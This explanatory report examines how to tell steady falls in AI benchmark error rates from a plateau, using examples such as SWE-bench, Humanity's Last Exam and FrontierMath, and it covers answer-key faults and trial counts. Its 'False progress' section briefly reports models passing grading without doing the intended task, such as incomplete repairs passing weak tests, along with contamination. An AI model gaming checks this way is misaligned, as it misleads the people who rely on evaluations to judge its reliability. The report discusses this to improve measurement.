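# Forecasting the reliability of AI systems: how to tell steady improvement from a plateau

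## What steady improvement and a plateau mean for error rates

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of text and then adjust it so that it answers questions and follows instructions. ChatGPT and Claude both run on language models. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, with tools that let it search the web, run code or edit files.

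Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers have widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, each from a real issue in an open-source software project. The model gets a description of the issue and the unrepaired code, and has to write a repair without seeing the tests that grade it. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an attempt succeeds only if every test passes, including those checking that nothing else broke. A model that solves 400 of the 500 problems, at one attempt each, has a success rate of 80% and an error rate of 20%.

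Success rates can rise very fast. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. It is less clear what happens to the remaining failures. The failure rate may keep falling by about the same fraction each year, or it may settle at a level that newer models hardly reduce. The two patterns look alike for quite a long time.

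### Capability and reliability

Suppose a model attempts the same task ten times and solves it six times. It is clearly capable of the task but not reliable, since a single attempt has a 40% chance of failing. The gap between capability and reliability widens with repeated attempts. If the attempts are independent, five of them will include at least one success about 99% of the time, but all five will succeed only about 8% of the time. One success is enough for a demonstration, but a company that runs the task every day needs the model to succeed every time.

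An average success rate over many tasks doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents that both score 60%. One always solves the same tasks and always fails the others, so its users can learn which tasks not to give it. The other succeeds six times in ten on every task, so users can't avoid its failures by choosing which tasks to give it. The paper gives the example of an airline's customer-service agent that approves three of five identical refund requests and denies the other two.

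Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model capable enough never to fail would be reliable, but think this matters little in practice while agents fail as often as they do on realistic tasks. It matters more as errors fall. If a model attempts each task twice, its results on a task can differ only if one attempt fails, so the share of tasks with mixed results cannot exceed twice the error rate. That limit is 40% at an error rate of 20%, which leaves plenty of room for erratic behavior, but only 1% at an error rate of 0.5%. Whether capability eventually brings consistency therefore depends on how far the error rate falls.

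In engineering, an older and stricter definition of reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can apply this definition to agents yet, because there is no agreement on what counts as failure, the range of tasks is open-ended and the surrounding software keeps changing. The error rate on a fixed set of tasks is a cruder measure, but researchers can compute it today and track it over time.

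### The two hypotheses as formulas

Let e0 be the error rate on a fixed set of tasks at some starting date, and e(t) the error rate t years later. Under steady improvement,

e(t) = e0 × 2^(−t/H)

where H is the halving time, the period in which the error rate falls by half. Under a plateau,

e(t) = f + (e0 − f) × 2^(−t/H)

where f is the error floor. Here only the part of the error rate above the floor halves in each period H, so e(t) creeps toward f and never goes below it.

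When f = 0, the plateau formula becomes the formula for steady improvement, so the dispute is about the size of f. Measurements can at best show that f is below some value, not that it is exactly zero.

Take a starting error rate of 10%, a halving time of one year and, for the plateau, a floor of 2%.

| Year | Error rate, steady improvement | Error rate, plateau | Errors removed that year, steady improvement | Errors removed that year, plateau |
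|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | – | – |
| 1 | 5% | 6% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 4% | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 3% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 2.5% | 50% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 50% | 10% |

Steady improvement and a plateau are hard to tell apart by shape on an ordinary percentage axis. Under steady improvement the success rate runs 90, 95, 97.5 and 98.75, with yearly gains of 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points. Under the plateau it runs 90, 94, 96 and 97, with gains of 4, 2 and 1. Both curves flatten, and someone who saw only the steady one would probably call it a plateau. Plotting the error rate on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, separates them. Steady improvement becomes a straight line because each year removes the same fraction of the errors, while the plateau still bends.

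Constantin made this mistake when she claimed that image recognition was "slowing down" because gains in percent accuracy were shrinking. She took back the claim in *more on progress in image recognition* (2017), where she instead plotted the negative logarithm of the error rate for six image benchmarks. The plotted values rose over time for all six, with one possible exception, and some rose in a clearly straight line.

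The logarithmic axis does not help much at the start, though. Nobody knows H in advance, and a fall in the error rate from 10% to 6% in a year could also come from steady improvement with a halving time of about 16 months and no floor. The error rate after two years would then be 3.6%, compared with 4% under the plateau. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, that means 18 failures instead of 20. After three years, it means 11 instead of 15.

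### Log-odds and nines

The logarithm of the error rate measures progress well for models that already succeed most of the time, but badly for weak ones. When a model's success rate rises from 1% to 10%, it succeeds ten times as often, but its error rate only falls from 99% to 90%.

The odds of success are the success rate divided by the error rate, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, one of 90% has odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of 2.2, and one of 99% has odds of 99 to 1 and log-odds of 4.6. Log-odds treat both ends of the scale alike, so going from 1% to 10% is the same size of step as going from 90% to 99%. In the worked example, the log-odds under steady improvement rise by a nearly constant amount, from 2.2 to 2.9, 3.7 and 4.4. Under the plateau they rise by less each time, from 2.2 to 2.8, 3.2 and 3.5, and approach a limit of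 3.9.

The Elo rating system in chess uses a scale of this sort. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* explains that the difference between two players' ratings is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds that the higher-rated player wins. A player rated 400 points above an opponent therefore has ten-to-one odds of winning.

If log-odds rise in a straight line from very low success rates to very high ones, the success rate follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The success rate should therefore flatten near 100% even when progress in log-odds is constant.

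Changing the axis can't correct for an uneven spread of task difficulty. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that a benchmark may contain many tasks of similar difficulty, so that a ten-point gain early on represents a different amount of real progress from a ten-point gain later. If a test has many easy tasks and a few very hard ones, scores will rise quickly and then stall even if the models improve steadily, and the bend will appear on a logarithmic axis too. A bend on one benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of a plateau in the models than it seems.

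Engineers often measure reliability in nines, where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine cuts the error rate to a tenth of what it was. In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, Gorman (2026) warns against reading the step from 90% to 99% as a 9% improvement rather than a tenfold one. A tenfold cut takes about 3.3 halvings, so if the error rate halves every year, each additional nine takes about 3.3 years.

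Andrej Karpathy, who led work on self-driving cars at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, used the same unit in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He described a "march of nines" in which every nine takes the same amount of work, and loosely recalled that his team got through two or three in about five years. That would mean the error rate halved every six to nine months. Karpathy rightly gave this as a reason to expect slow progress from demonstration to product. But if each nine takes the same work and developers do the same amount of work each year, improvement is steady and the error rate has no floor.

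Gorman is more pessimistic. He agrees that each nine is about as hard as the last, but suspects that beyond some point the next one costs more than it is worth. Error rates would then level off because nobody would pay to lower them further, and the curve would look the same as if the technology had reached its limit. He bases this on experience with high-integrity software, where this kind of levelling off does happen, but he offers no measurements of AI models over time.

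### Three meanings of "plateau"

In the narrowest sense, a plateau means that newer versions of a model score little or no better on one benchmark. SWE-bench Verified seemed to have reached one in early 2026, when the best score had risen only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. Its engineers reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and found that 59.4% had faults in their tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. If no model could get past the faults, the error rate could not fall below 16%, however capable the models were.

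The error rate later fell below that apparent floor. In April 2026 a commenter on the forum LessWrong, under a post on the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, noted that Anthropic's new model had scored 93.9%, against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. That is a drop of about two thirds in the error rate. The commenter had expected scores to level off well below 100%. Some of the gain may come from memorization, since OpenAI had found that the leading models it examined, all older than Mythos Preview, had seen some of the problems or solutions in training.

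Counting faulty tasks is an unreliable way to find the floor on a benchmark's error rate, because some faults make tasks easier. Weak tests, for example, let incomplete repairs pass. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken, yet models had already passed 80% of its tasks.

A larger claim is that the best score of any model has stopped rising on every benchmark. A single benchmark is poor evidence for this, because most benchmarks eventually stop measuring progress. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and found nearly half saturated. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test allows. Stagnation, which a new kind of model may end, is when the top models are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum. In practice they treat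 the best score so far as the maximum, so their count cannot cleanly separate benchmarks with no room left for improvement from those where models are stuck. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) deals with the short useful life of single benchmarks by placing many of them, and the models, on one numerical scale.

Another option is to measure something without an upper limit, such as the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of time horizons to put progress on a roughly straight line. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-curve to them instead. Time horizons don't have to flatten the way percentages do below 100%, so an S-curve here would mean a real slowdown. However, the fit rests on few data points, and the paper leaves open whether progress will plateau. Nine months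 later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for the evaluation group METR that public models were still advancing fast, which is hard to reconcile with a general plateau in 2026.

A plateau can also mean that reliability stands still while capability rises. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and injected faults. Success rates climbed, but a combined score for consistency, robustness and the models' ability to identify their own failures rose only a little. In one caption, they call this "an industry-wide plateau". This overstates their results, which include moderate gains on customer-service tasks and better calibration in recent models. On their public dashboard, Princeton University's *HAL Reliability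 Evaluation*, they write more cautiously that reliability "lags behind". The benchmarks have only 26 and 165 tasks, so a lag is about as much as the data can support.

### Why the difference matters

Whether error rates keep falling or level off determines how much checking people who delegate work can ever give up. Rabanser and colleagues remark that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable on its own. In the worked example, a regulator who allows unsupervised use only below an error rate of 1% would allow it after 3.3 years under steady improvement and never under the plateau. Planners face the widest range of outcomes because the two paths keep diverging. After ten years, 100,000 delegated tasks would produce about 10 failures under steady improvement and about 2,000 under the plateau. Planners also have to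 ask whether a benchmark trend applies to their own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that the trend greatly overstates what models do there.

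## How fast error rates fall on hard tests

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions in mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities. At its release in early 2025, the best model answered 8% correctly, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 using tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The error rate fell from 92% to 25.8% in about 22 months, which is 1.8 halvings, or one roughly every 12 months.

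The error rate fell much faster on FrontierMath Tier 4, a small set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved. The error rate therefore fell from about 95% to 2.4% in 14 months, halving every 2.6 months on average.

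The second figure is fragile. Scores on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* cover only the 41 private problems out of 43, so a score of 97.6% means the model failed one problem. If it had failed two, the halving time would have been 3.3 months.

The scores in between did not rise evenly. In July 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini led with 6.3%, or three of the 48 private problems then in the set, while most leading models solved none (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). That autumn Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reported a new record of 10%, which GPT-5 Pro soon raised to 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*). Gemini 3 Pro then reached 19%, and in the first half of 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). On June 12, 2026 Epoch AI replaced the problem set with a corrected one,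 on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% (Epoch AI, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

The error rate took most of a year to fall from 94% to 62%, then dropped to 12% within months. A month before the correction, traders in *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a market on the forecasting site Manifold, gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of the year. Part of the jump came from better models and part from better problems, and the headline scores don't separate the two.

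### Why scores follow an S-curve

The tasks in a benchmark differ in difficulty. While models are weak, they fail almost every task, and a better model adds only the few easiest ones. The score rises fastest as the models' ability passes through the range of difficulty where most of the tasks lie. After that, only the hardest tasks remain unsolved, and the score rises more slowly.

Even if the models improve at a constant pace, the halving time of the error rate gets shorter along this curve as the success rate rises. If the log-odds of success rise by a fixed amount s each month, the fraction of errors that disappears in a month is about s times the success rate. On Humanity's Last Exam, the log-odds rose by about 0.16 a month on average. That pace removes about 1.3% of the errors per month at a success rate of 8%, and about 12% at a success rate of 74%.

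This explains most of the apparent acceleration on that benchmark. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gave the leading score in April 2026 as 44.7%, from Google's Gemini 3.1. Until then the error rate had halved about every 20 months, and from then until November it halved in a little over six months. The odds of success, however, doubled about every 4.7 months before April and about every 3.8 months after. The tools Claude Fable 5.2 had could easily account for the modest remaining speed-up.

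### Whether there is a common rate

The same arithmetic works for other tests. MMLU is an older set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to genetics, and Lee lists its scores from 2020 to 2025. Terminal-Bench 4 is a set of tasks for agents. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that two Google models released a little over seven months apart scored 4% and 57% on it. The SWE-Bench Pro row uses OpenAI's figures for the rise over eight months.

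| Benchmark | Period | Best score (Terminal-Bench: Google only) | Errors halve every | Odds of success double every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020–2023 | 43.9% to 86.4% | 18 months | 12 months |
| MMLU | 2023–2025 | 86.4% to 90.2% | 51 months | 45 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | early 2025–Nov 2026 | 8% to 74.2% | 12 months | 4.4 months |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 8 months | 23.3% to 80.3% | 4.1 months | 2.1 months |
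| Terminal-Bench 4 | Feb–Sep 2026 | 4% to 57% | 6 months | 1.4 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Jul 2025–Sep 2026 | 5% to 97.6% | 2.6 months | 1.5 months |

There is no common halving time. Error rates took about twenty times longer to halve in the slowest row than in the fastest. Odds of success are a fairer way to compare tests at different stages of the S-curve, but they show no common rate either, and the gap between the slowest and fastest rows grows to about thirty times. Using odds brings only some rows closer together. Terminal-Bench 4 and Tier 4 have very different halving times, but the odds of success rose at nearly the same pace on both. The odds rose about a third as fast on Humanity's Last Exam. The very slow second stretch of MMLU has a different cause, its answer key.

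A model's error rate can vary widely between tests in the same field. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them, an error rate of 97%, compared with 2.4% on Tier 4. Results on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, fell in between. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven basically right on the second batch, in June 2026. A lead on one test also does not always carry over to another. *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on noze's company blog, points out that the model came last on Humanity's Last Exam in the same tables that showed its 97.6% on Tier 4.

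A halving time therefore depends on the set of tasks as much as on the models. The tests in the table are also unrepresentative, because people mostly quote tests whose scores have changed.

### What tools, effort settings and revisions do to the figures

A model's score depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes it the task and handles its replies. The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small unfamiliar games that an agent has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. At the same setting, it scored 98.6% in a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

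The shortfall from a perfect score was 37.3 points in the standard harness and 1.4 in the other, with the same model. That difference equals almost five halvings of the error rate, or nearly five years of progress at the pace of Humanity's Last Exam. Effort settings had a smaller effect. Raising effort from medium to maximum increased the score from 38.6% to 62.7% in the standard harness, while scores in the other harness stayed between 98.4% and 99.9%. Someone who compared last year's model in a plain harness with this year's in a tailored one would see errors fall sharply, largely because the software had changed.

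The effect is milder on FrontierMath. In November 2025, Epoch AI multiplied its token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write during a problem) by ten because models were increasingly running into the limit. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) found that the larger budget raised GPT-5's score on the easier Tiers 1–3 from 25% to 29%.

Some errors come from broken connections rather than from the model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists attempts that failed because the connection to the developer's servers kept breaking. Epoch AI retried these at least ten times and then marked them wrong. This happened to Gemini 3 Pro on three of the 48 Tier 4 problems, which capped its score at 94%. The cap hardly matters at a success rate of 19%, but for a model near the top of the scale, such failures would make up most of the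 measured error rate.

Developers' own scores can also differ from those of outside evaluators. OpenAI's results on FrontierMath have differed from Epoch AI's, and Epoch AI says OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal harness, more computation per problem, or a different subset of the problems.

Revising a test's questions can change a model's score as much as switching to a new model does. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam with outside experts and several AI models. Only 668 passed without changes. The team repaired 1,143 others and set aside the remaining 689 because it could not establish whether they were sound. It then tested leading models on the text-only questions, before and after the repairs. Scores rose by about 8 to 12 points, with Gemini 3 Pro going from 40.4% to 48.2% and GPT-5.2 from 33.4% to 43.3%.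 On the questions whose wording or answer the team had changed, GPT-5.2 went from 14.4% to 52.5%.

The reviewers, who work at the AI developer Alibaba, used models to flag suspicious questions and propose repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but giving the most scrutiny to questions that models miss will tend to raise models' scores. Even so, the repairs affect far too large a share of the benchmark to ignore, and they make the 12-month halving time on the original questions a rough figure.

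### Faulty answer keys and the false plateau

Suppose 3% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong. A perfect model fails those questions, so its score stalls at 97%. More generally, if k is the share of questions on which a correct answer counts as wrong, and e is the model's real error rate on the rest, the measured error rate is

m = k + (1 − k) × e

This has the same form as the plateau formula, with k as the error floor. If the real error rate halves each year from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, and k is 3%, the measured rate falls from 12.7% to 7.9%, 5.4% and 4.2%. The yearly reduction shrinks from 38% to 31% and then 22%, although the models keep improving at the same rate. The bend remains on a logarithmic axis, so someone has to check the questions.

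Lee estimates that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, which makes a score much above 93% practically impossible without cheating. Subtracting this 6.5% floor from models' error rates changes how fast they appear to fall.

| Year | Model | Measured error rate | Error rate above a 6.5% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 56.1% | 49.6% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 13.6% | 7.1% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 11.3% | 4.8% |
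| 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 9.8% | 3.3% |

The measured error rate fell by 17% from 2023 to 2024 and by 13% the year after, which looks like a plateau. But the part above the floor fell by 32% and then 31%, so improvement looks steady once the floor is subtracted. This result depends on the exact height of the floor. If the floor were 8%, the yearly reductions would be 41% and 45%, and progress would seem to speed up. When the error rate is close to the floor, a small mistake about the answer key can change which hypothesis the data support.

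Agent benchmarks have the same problem, often in a worse form. Tau-bench is a simulated customer-service desk where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) audited its 50 airline tasks and found errors in 24, such as wrong reference answers or ambiguous instructions. If none of those 24 could be passed, the best possible score would be 52%. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26 tasks for their main results, and found that every agent they compared was considerably more accurate on them than on the full set. The agents also looked better calibrated, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer no longer loses marks for overconfidence. Their consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so the faulty tasks don't explain why the agents behave erratically.

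FrontierMath also nearly produced a false plateau. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%, had been solved at least once by some model. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, but the last doubling of the number of runs added only 1.5 points. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another hundred tries at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none. Epoch AI guessed that all the models then available would together solve less than 70% of the problems, however many times they were run. The estimate allowed for flaws in 10% of the problems, which Epoch AI called conservative.

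The later audit led Epoch AI to correct 123 of the 300 problems in these tiers and remove five more, 43% in total. Repeated attempts cannot reveal such flaws, because a model fails a problem with a wrong answer key every time, just as it fails one that is too hard. Epoch AI's claim covered only the models of October 2025, so Claude Fable 5's 87% on the corrected problems in June 2026 doesn't refute it. But anyone who had read the cap as a limit of the technology would have been badly wrong, partly because of errors in the test.

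Faulty answer keys do not account for all the leftover errors, though. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned parts of fifteen older benchmarks that many researchers regarded as finished, from one-step arithmetic to reading comprehension. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand any question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers and threw out badly written questions. They call the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks, meaning a score of 100% should be possible.

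On SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 after cleaning, so about three quarters of the apparent failures came from flaws in the benchmark. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, about half did. But nearly all of the 24 models still made mistakes on nearly every benchmark. The best, OpenAI's o1 at high effort, had an average error rate of 0.75% across the text benchmarks, and the worst had 11%.

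Some of the remaining errors followed a pattern. When asked how many six-seat buses 4,422 students need, one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided to get 737, then rounded up to 738 even though the division was exact. It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number. When asked which of two events happened second, three other models named the first event more than 85% of the time.

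These models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but comparing them with each other is more useful. On the cleaned questions, the more capable models generally made fewer mistakes, with error rates down to a fraction of a percent and no sign of levelling off at a shared minimum. This pattern could not have been seen on the original benchmarks, because on many of them the faulty questions outnumbered the models' real errors.

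### False progress

Scores can also rise faster than ability. The simplest cause is contamination, in which questions or answers leak into the training data and the model remembers them. Epoch AI can check for this on FrontierMath because OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems and their solutions but not to the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others, the opposite of what leakage would produce. On Tiers 1–3, however, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the check rules out only a large effect.

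Keeping questions secret doesn't stop developers from training a model on many tasks of the same form. The model then improves more on the test than on the work the test represents. A new test of the same skill can reveal this. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze. The model may have remembered famous flaws or practiced on that kind of case, or the new version may have had harder tasks. Under any of these explanations, the 100% score did not mean that the model could exploit every flaw it met.

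Models can also pass a benchmark's grading without doing the intended task, as when incomplete repairs pass weak tests on coding benchmarks. FrontierMath guards against lucky guesses by asking for answers that are typically large whole numbers or complicated expressions, but it does not grade how a model reaches them. On one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Epoch AI allows web searches, so this was not cheating. But the success shows that the model could find the result, not necessarily that it could derive it, which is what the author meant to test.

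Dropping tests once they saturate also distorts the picture of progress, though less obviously. Vendrow and colleagues write that a benchmark usually starts with scores below 50%, levels off at around 90% to 95%, and goes out of use when people attribute the remaining errors to bad questions. Lee notes that AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU, and METR's time-horizon tasks were close to saturation by April 2026. Researchers then move to a harder test, where scores start low and rise again. The tests in use at any time are therefore mostly on the steep part of their S-curves, which makes progress look fast. Improvement from 95% to 99.9%, which would show whether error rates keep halving, gets little attention.

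Replacing a benchmark may also change what is measured. In a May 2026 newsletter item listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI wrote that new reasoning benchmarks must give up at least one of four features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, or an advantage for human experts over AI. Results from tests that have longer tasks or are harder to grade cannot simply extend the old error curve. Indexes that combine benchmarks can hide such a break. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) listed the model at 61 on one such index on September 3, 2026. Its score was 53 on September 30, most likely because the index, not the model, had changed.

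### What a sound series needs

A series that can tell steady improvement from a plateau needs a fixed, private set of tasks and an audit of its answer key. The audit should start from a random sample. *SALUS* (2026) reports a manual review of 200 tasks drawn at random from the 1,534 in BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn plain-language questions into database queries. Of the 200 tasks, 68 (34%) were wrong. BIRD's makers changed 21 of those in a November 2025 update, but the other 47, almost a quarter of the sample, were still faulty.

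Checking only the questions that models fail takes less work, but it leaves the lowest achievable error rate unknown. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of questions about long documents, started from answers that one system gave confidently and that scored zero. It acknowledges that the overall share of faulty questions "remains unmeasured" as a result. Such an audit also misses questions where a wrong answer matches a wrong answer key, so its corrections mostly raise scores.

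Correcting errors in a test conflicts with keeping its tasks the same. Scoring the old models again on the corrected tasks resolves this conflict. Epoch AI did this on a small scale in January 2026, when it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI could regrade its stored answers. For the other, it had to correct the problem and rerun every model that had scored above 10%. Stored answers for each task make such repairs much easier, which is a practical reason for the item-level publication that AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) recommends. They also show whether a new model has eliminated old failures or only replaced them with others.

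Conditions have to stay constant as well. Adamczewski and Bloom run every model on the same problems, without human help and with a budget of $300 per problem. A fixed budget buys more computation when prices fall, so it doesn't keep conditions quite constant. A fixed number of tokens avoids this but can hold back models that work for longer. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that a fixed harness may also badly understate what a new model can do. The safest course is to report two curves, one under the original conditions and one under the best conditions available at each date, and to continue both after the benchmark saturates.

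## How many trials it takes to show that failures are rare

A measured error rate comes from a limited number of trials, so luck moves it away from the true rate. The standard error gives the typical size of that gap. For an error rate e measured on n independent trials, it is

SE = √(e × (1 − e) / n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. A model that fails 100 of 500 tasks has an error rate of 20% with a standard error of 1.8 points, so its true rate probably lies between 16.5% and 23.5%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged developers to print the standard error beside every score, which few of them did at the time.

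Rare failures are harder to measure. If a model fails 5 of 500 tasks, its measured error rate is 1%, but an exact calculation (the formula above is unreliable with so few failures) puts the true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%, a range of almost three halvings. Relative precision depends almost entirely on the number of failures observed. Measuring a rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 96 failures, which means 9,600 trials at an error rate of 1% and 96,000 at 0.1%. Each time the error rate halves, measuring it equally well takes twice as many trials.

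### The rule of three

If a model never fails, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the true error rate were certainly zero. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate p could be before a clean record became implausible. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This is the rule of three: no failures in n trials bounds the error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show a success rate of 99.9%, a tester needs about 3,000 clean trials. If one failure turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs some 4,740 trials instead.

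The test is also hard to pass. A model that succeeds 99.9% of the time has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance, it must fail less than once in 13,000 trials, a failure rate about 13 times lower than the test requires it to demonstrate.

### Detecting a difference

Planning a comparison takes two more choices. The significance level is the chance of finding a difference where none exists, usually 5%. Power is the chance of finding a real difference of a given size, usually 80%. With these values, the number of trials for each of two models with error rates e1 and e2 is

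n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [e1(1 − e1) + e2(1 − e2)] / (e1 − e2)²

Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 trials of each model. In those trials, the older model would fail about 47 times and the newer one about 23 times.

Checking a forecast is cheaper, because only the measured rate has sampling error. In the earlier example with a 2% floor, steady improvement predicts an error rate of 1.25% after three years, while the plateau gives 3%. The formula for one measured rate e1 against a fixed prediction e0 is

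n = [1.96 × √(e0(1 − e0)) + 0.84 × √(e1(1 − e1))]² / (e1 − e0)²

which gives about 430 trials. The model would fail about five times if improvement were steady and 13 times on the plateau. With such small counts the formula is slightly optimistic, and the real power is nearer 75%. The calculation also takes the halving time as known. Someone who commits to a halving time in advance is therefore much easier to prove wrong than someone who fits it afterwards.

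Many benchmarks that developers use to test agents are smaller than this.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Upper limit on the error rate after a perfect score | Failures expected at an error rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-bench airline, sound tasks only | 26 | 10.9% | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, private problems | 41 | 7.0% | 0.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0.6% | 5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 0.12% | 25 |

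SWE-bench Verified is just large enough for the forecast check, if all its tasks are sound. Even Humanity's Last Exam is too small to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% between two separately tested models.

Running both models on the same tasks and comparing their scores task by task, as Miller recommends, can help because differences in task difficulty cancel out. If the newer model fails only on tasks that the older one also failed, about 1,600 tasks are enough to detect the fall in the failure rate. If their failures are unrelated, it again takes 4,700. Miller's rule of thumb that a new benchmark should have at least 1,000 questions comes from an example with a three-point difference, which is far too coarse for models that fail 1% of the time.

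### Why repeats are not new trials

Reaching 3,000 trials by repeating a few tasks is less informative than running 3,000 different tasks, because attempts at the same task share its difficulty and tend to succeed or fail together. If a model completes 50 tasks 60 times each without a failure, it is dependable on those 50. It could still fail up to about 6% of the time on other tasks of the same kind, because the test sampled only 50 of them.

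Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected the data to measure this dependence. They ran three open models in two harnesses, at two settings for output randomness, ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One of these agents succeeded in 34.4% of its attempts. It succeeded five times out of five on 15.5% of the tasks, compared with the 0.5% expected if every attempt had been an independent draw with a 34.4% chance of success.

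Scores for whole runs also varied, with each agent's best and worst of ten runs differing by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the randomness to zero did not remove the variation. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical spread, it takes nine runs of each agent to detect a two-point improvement and 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

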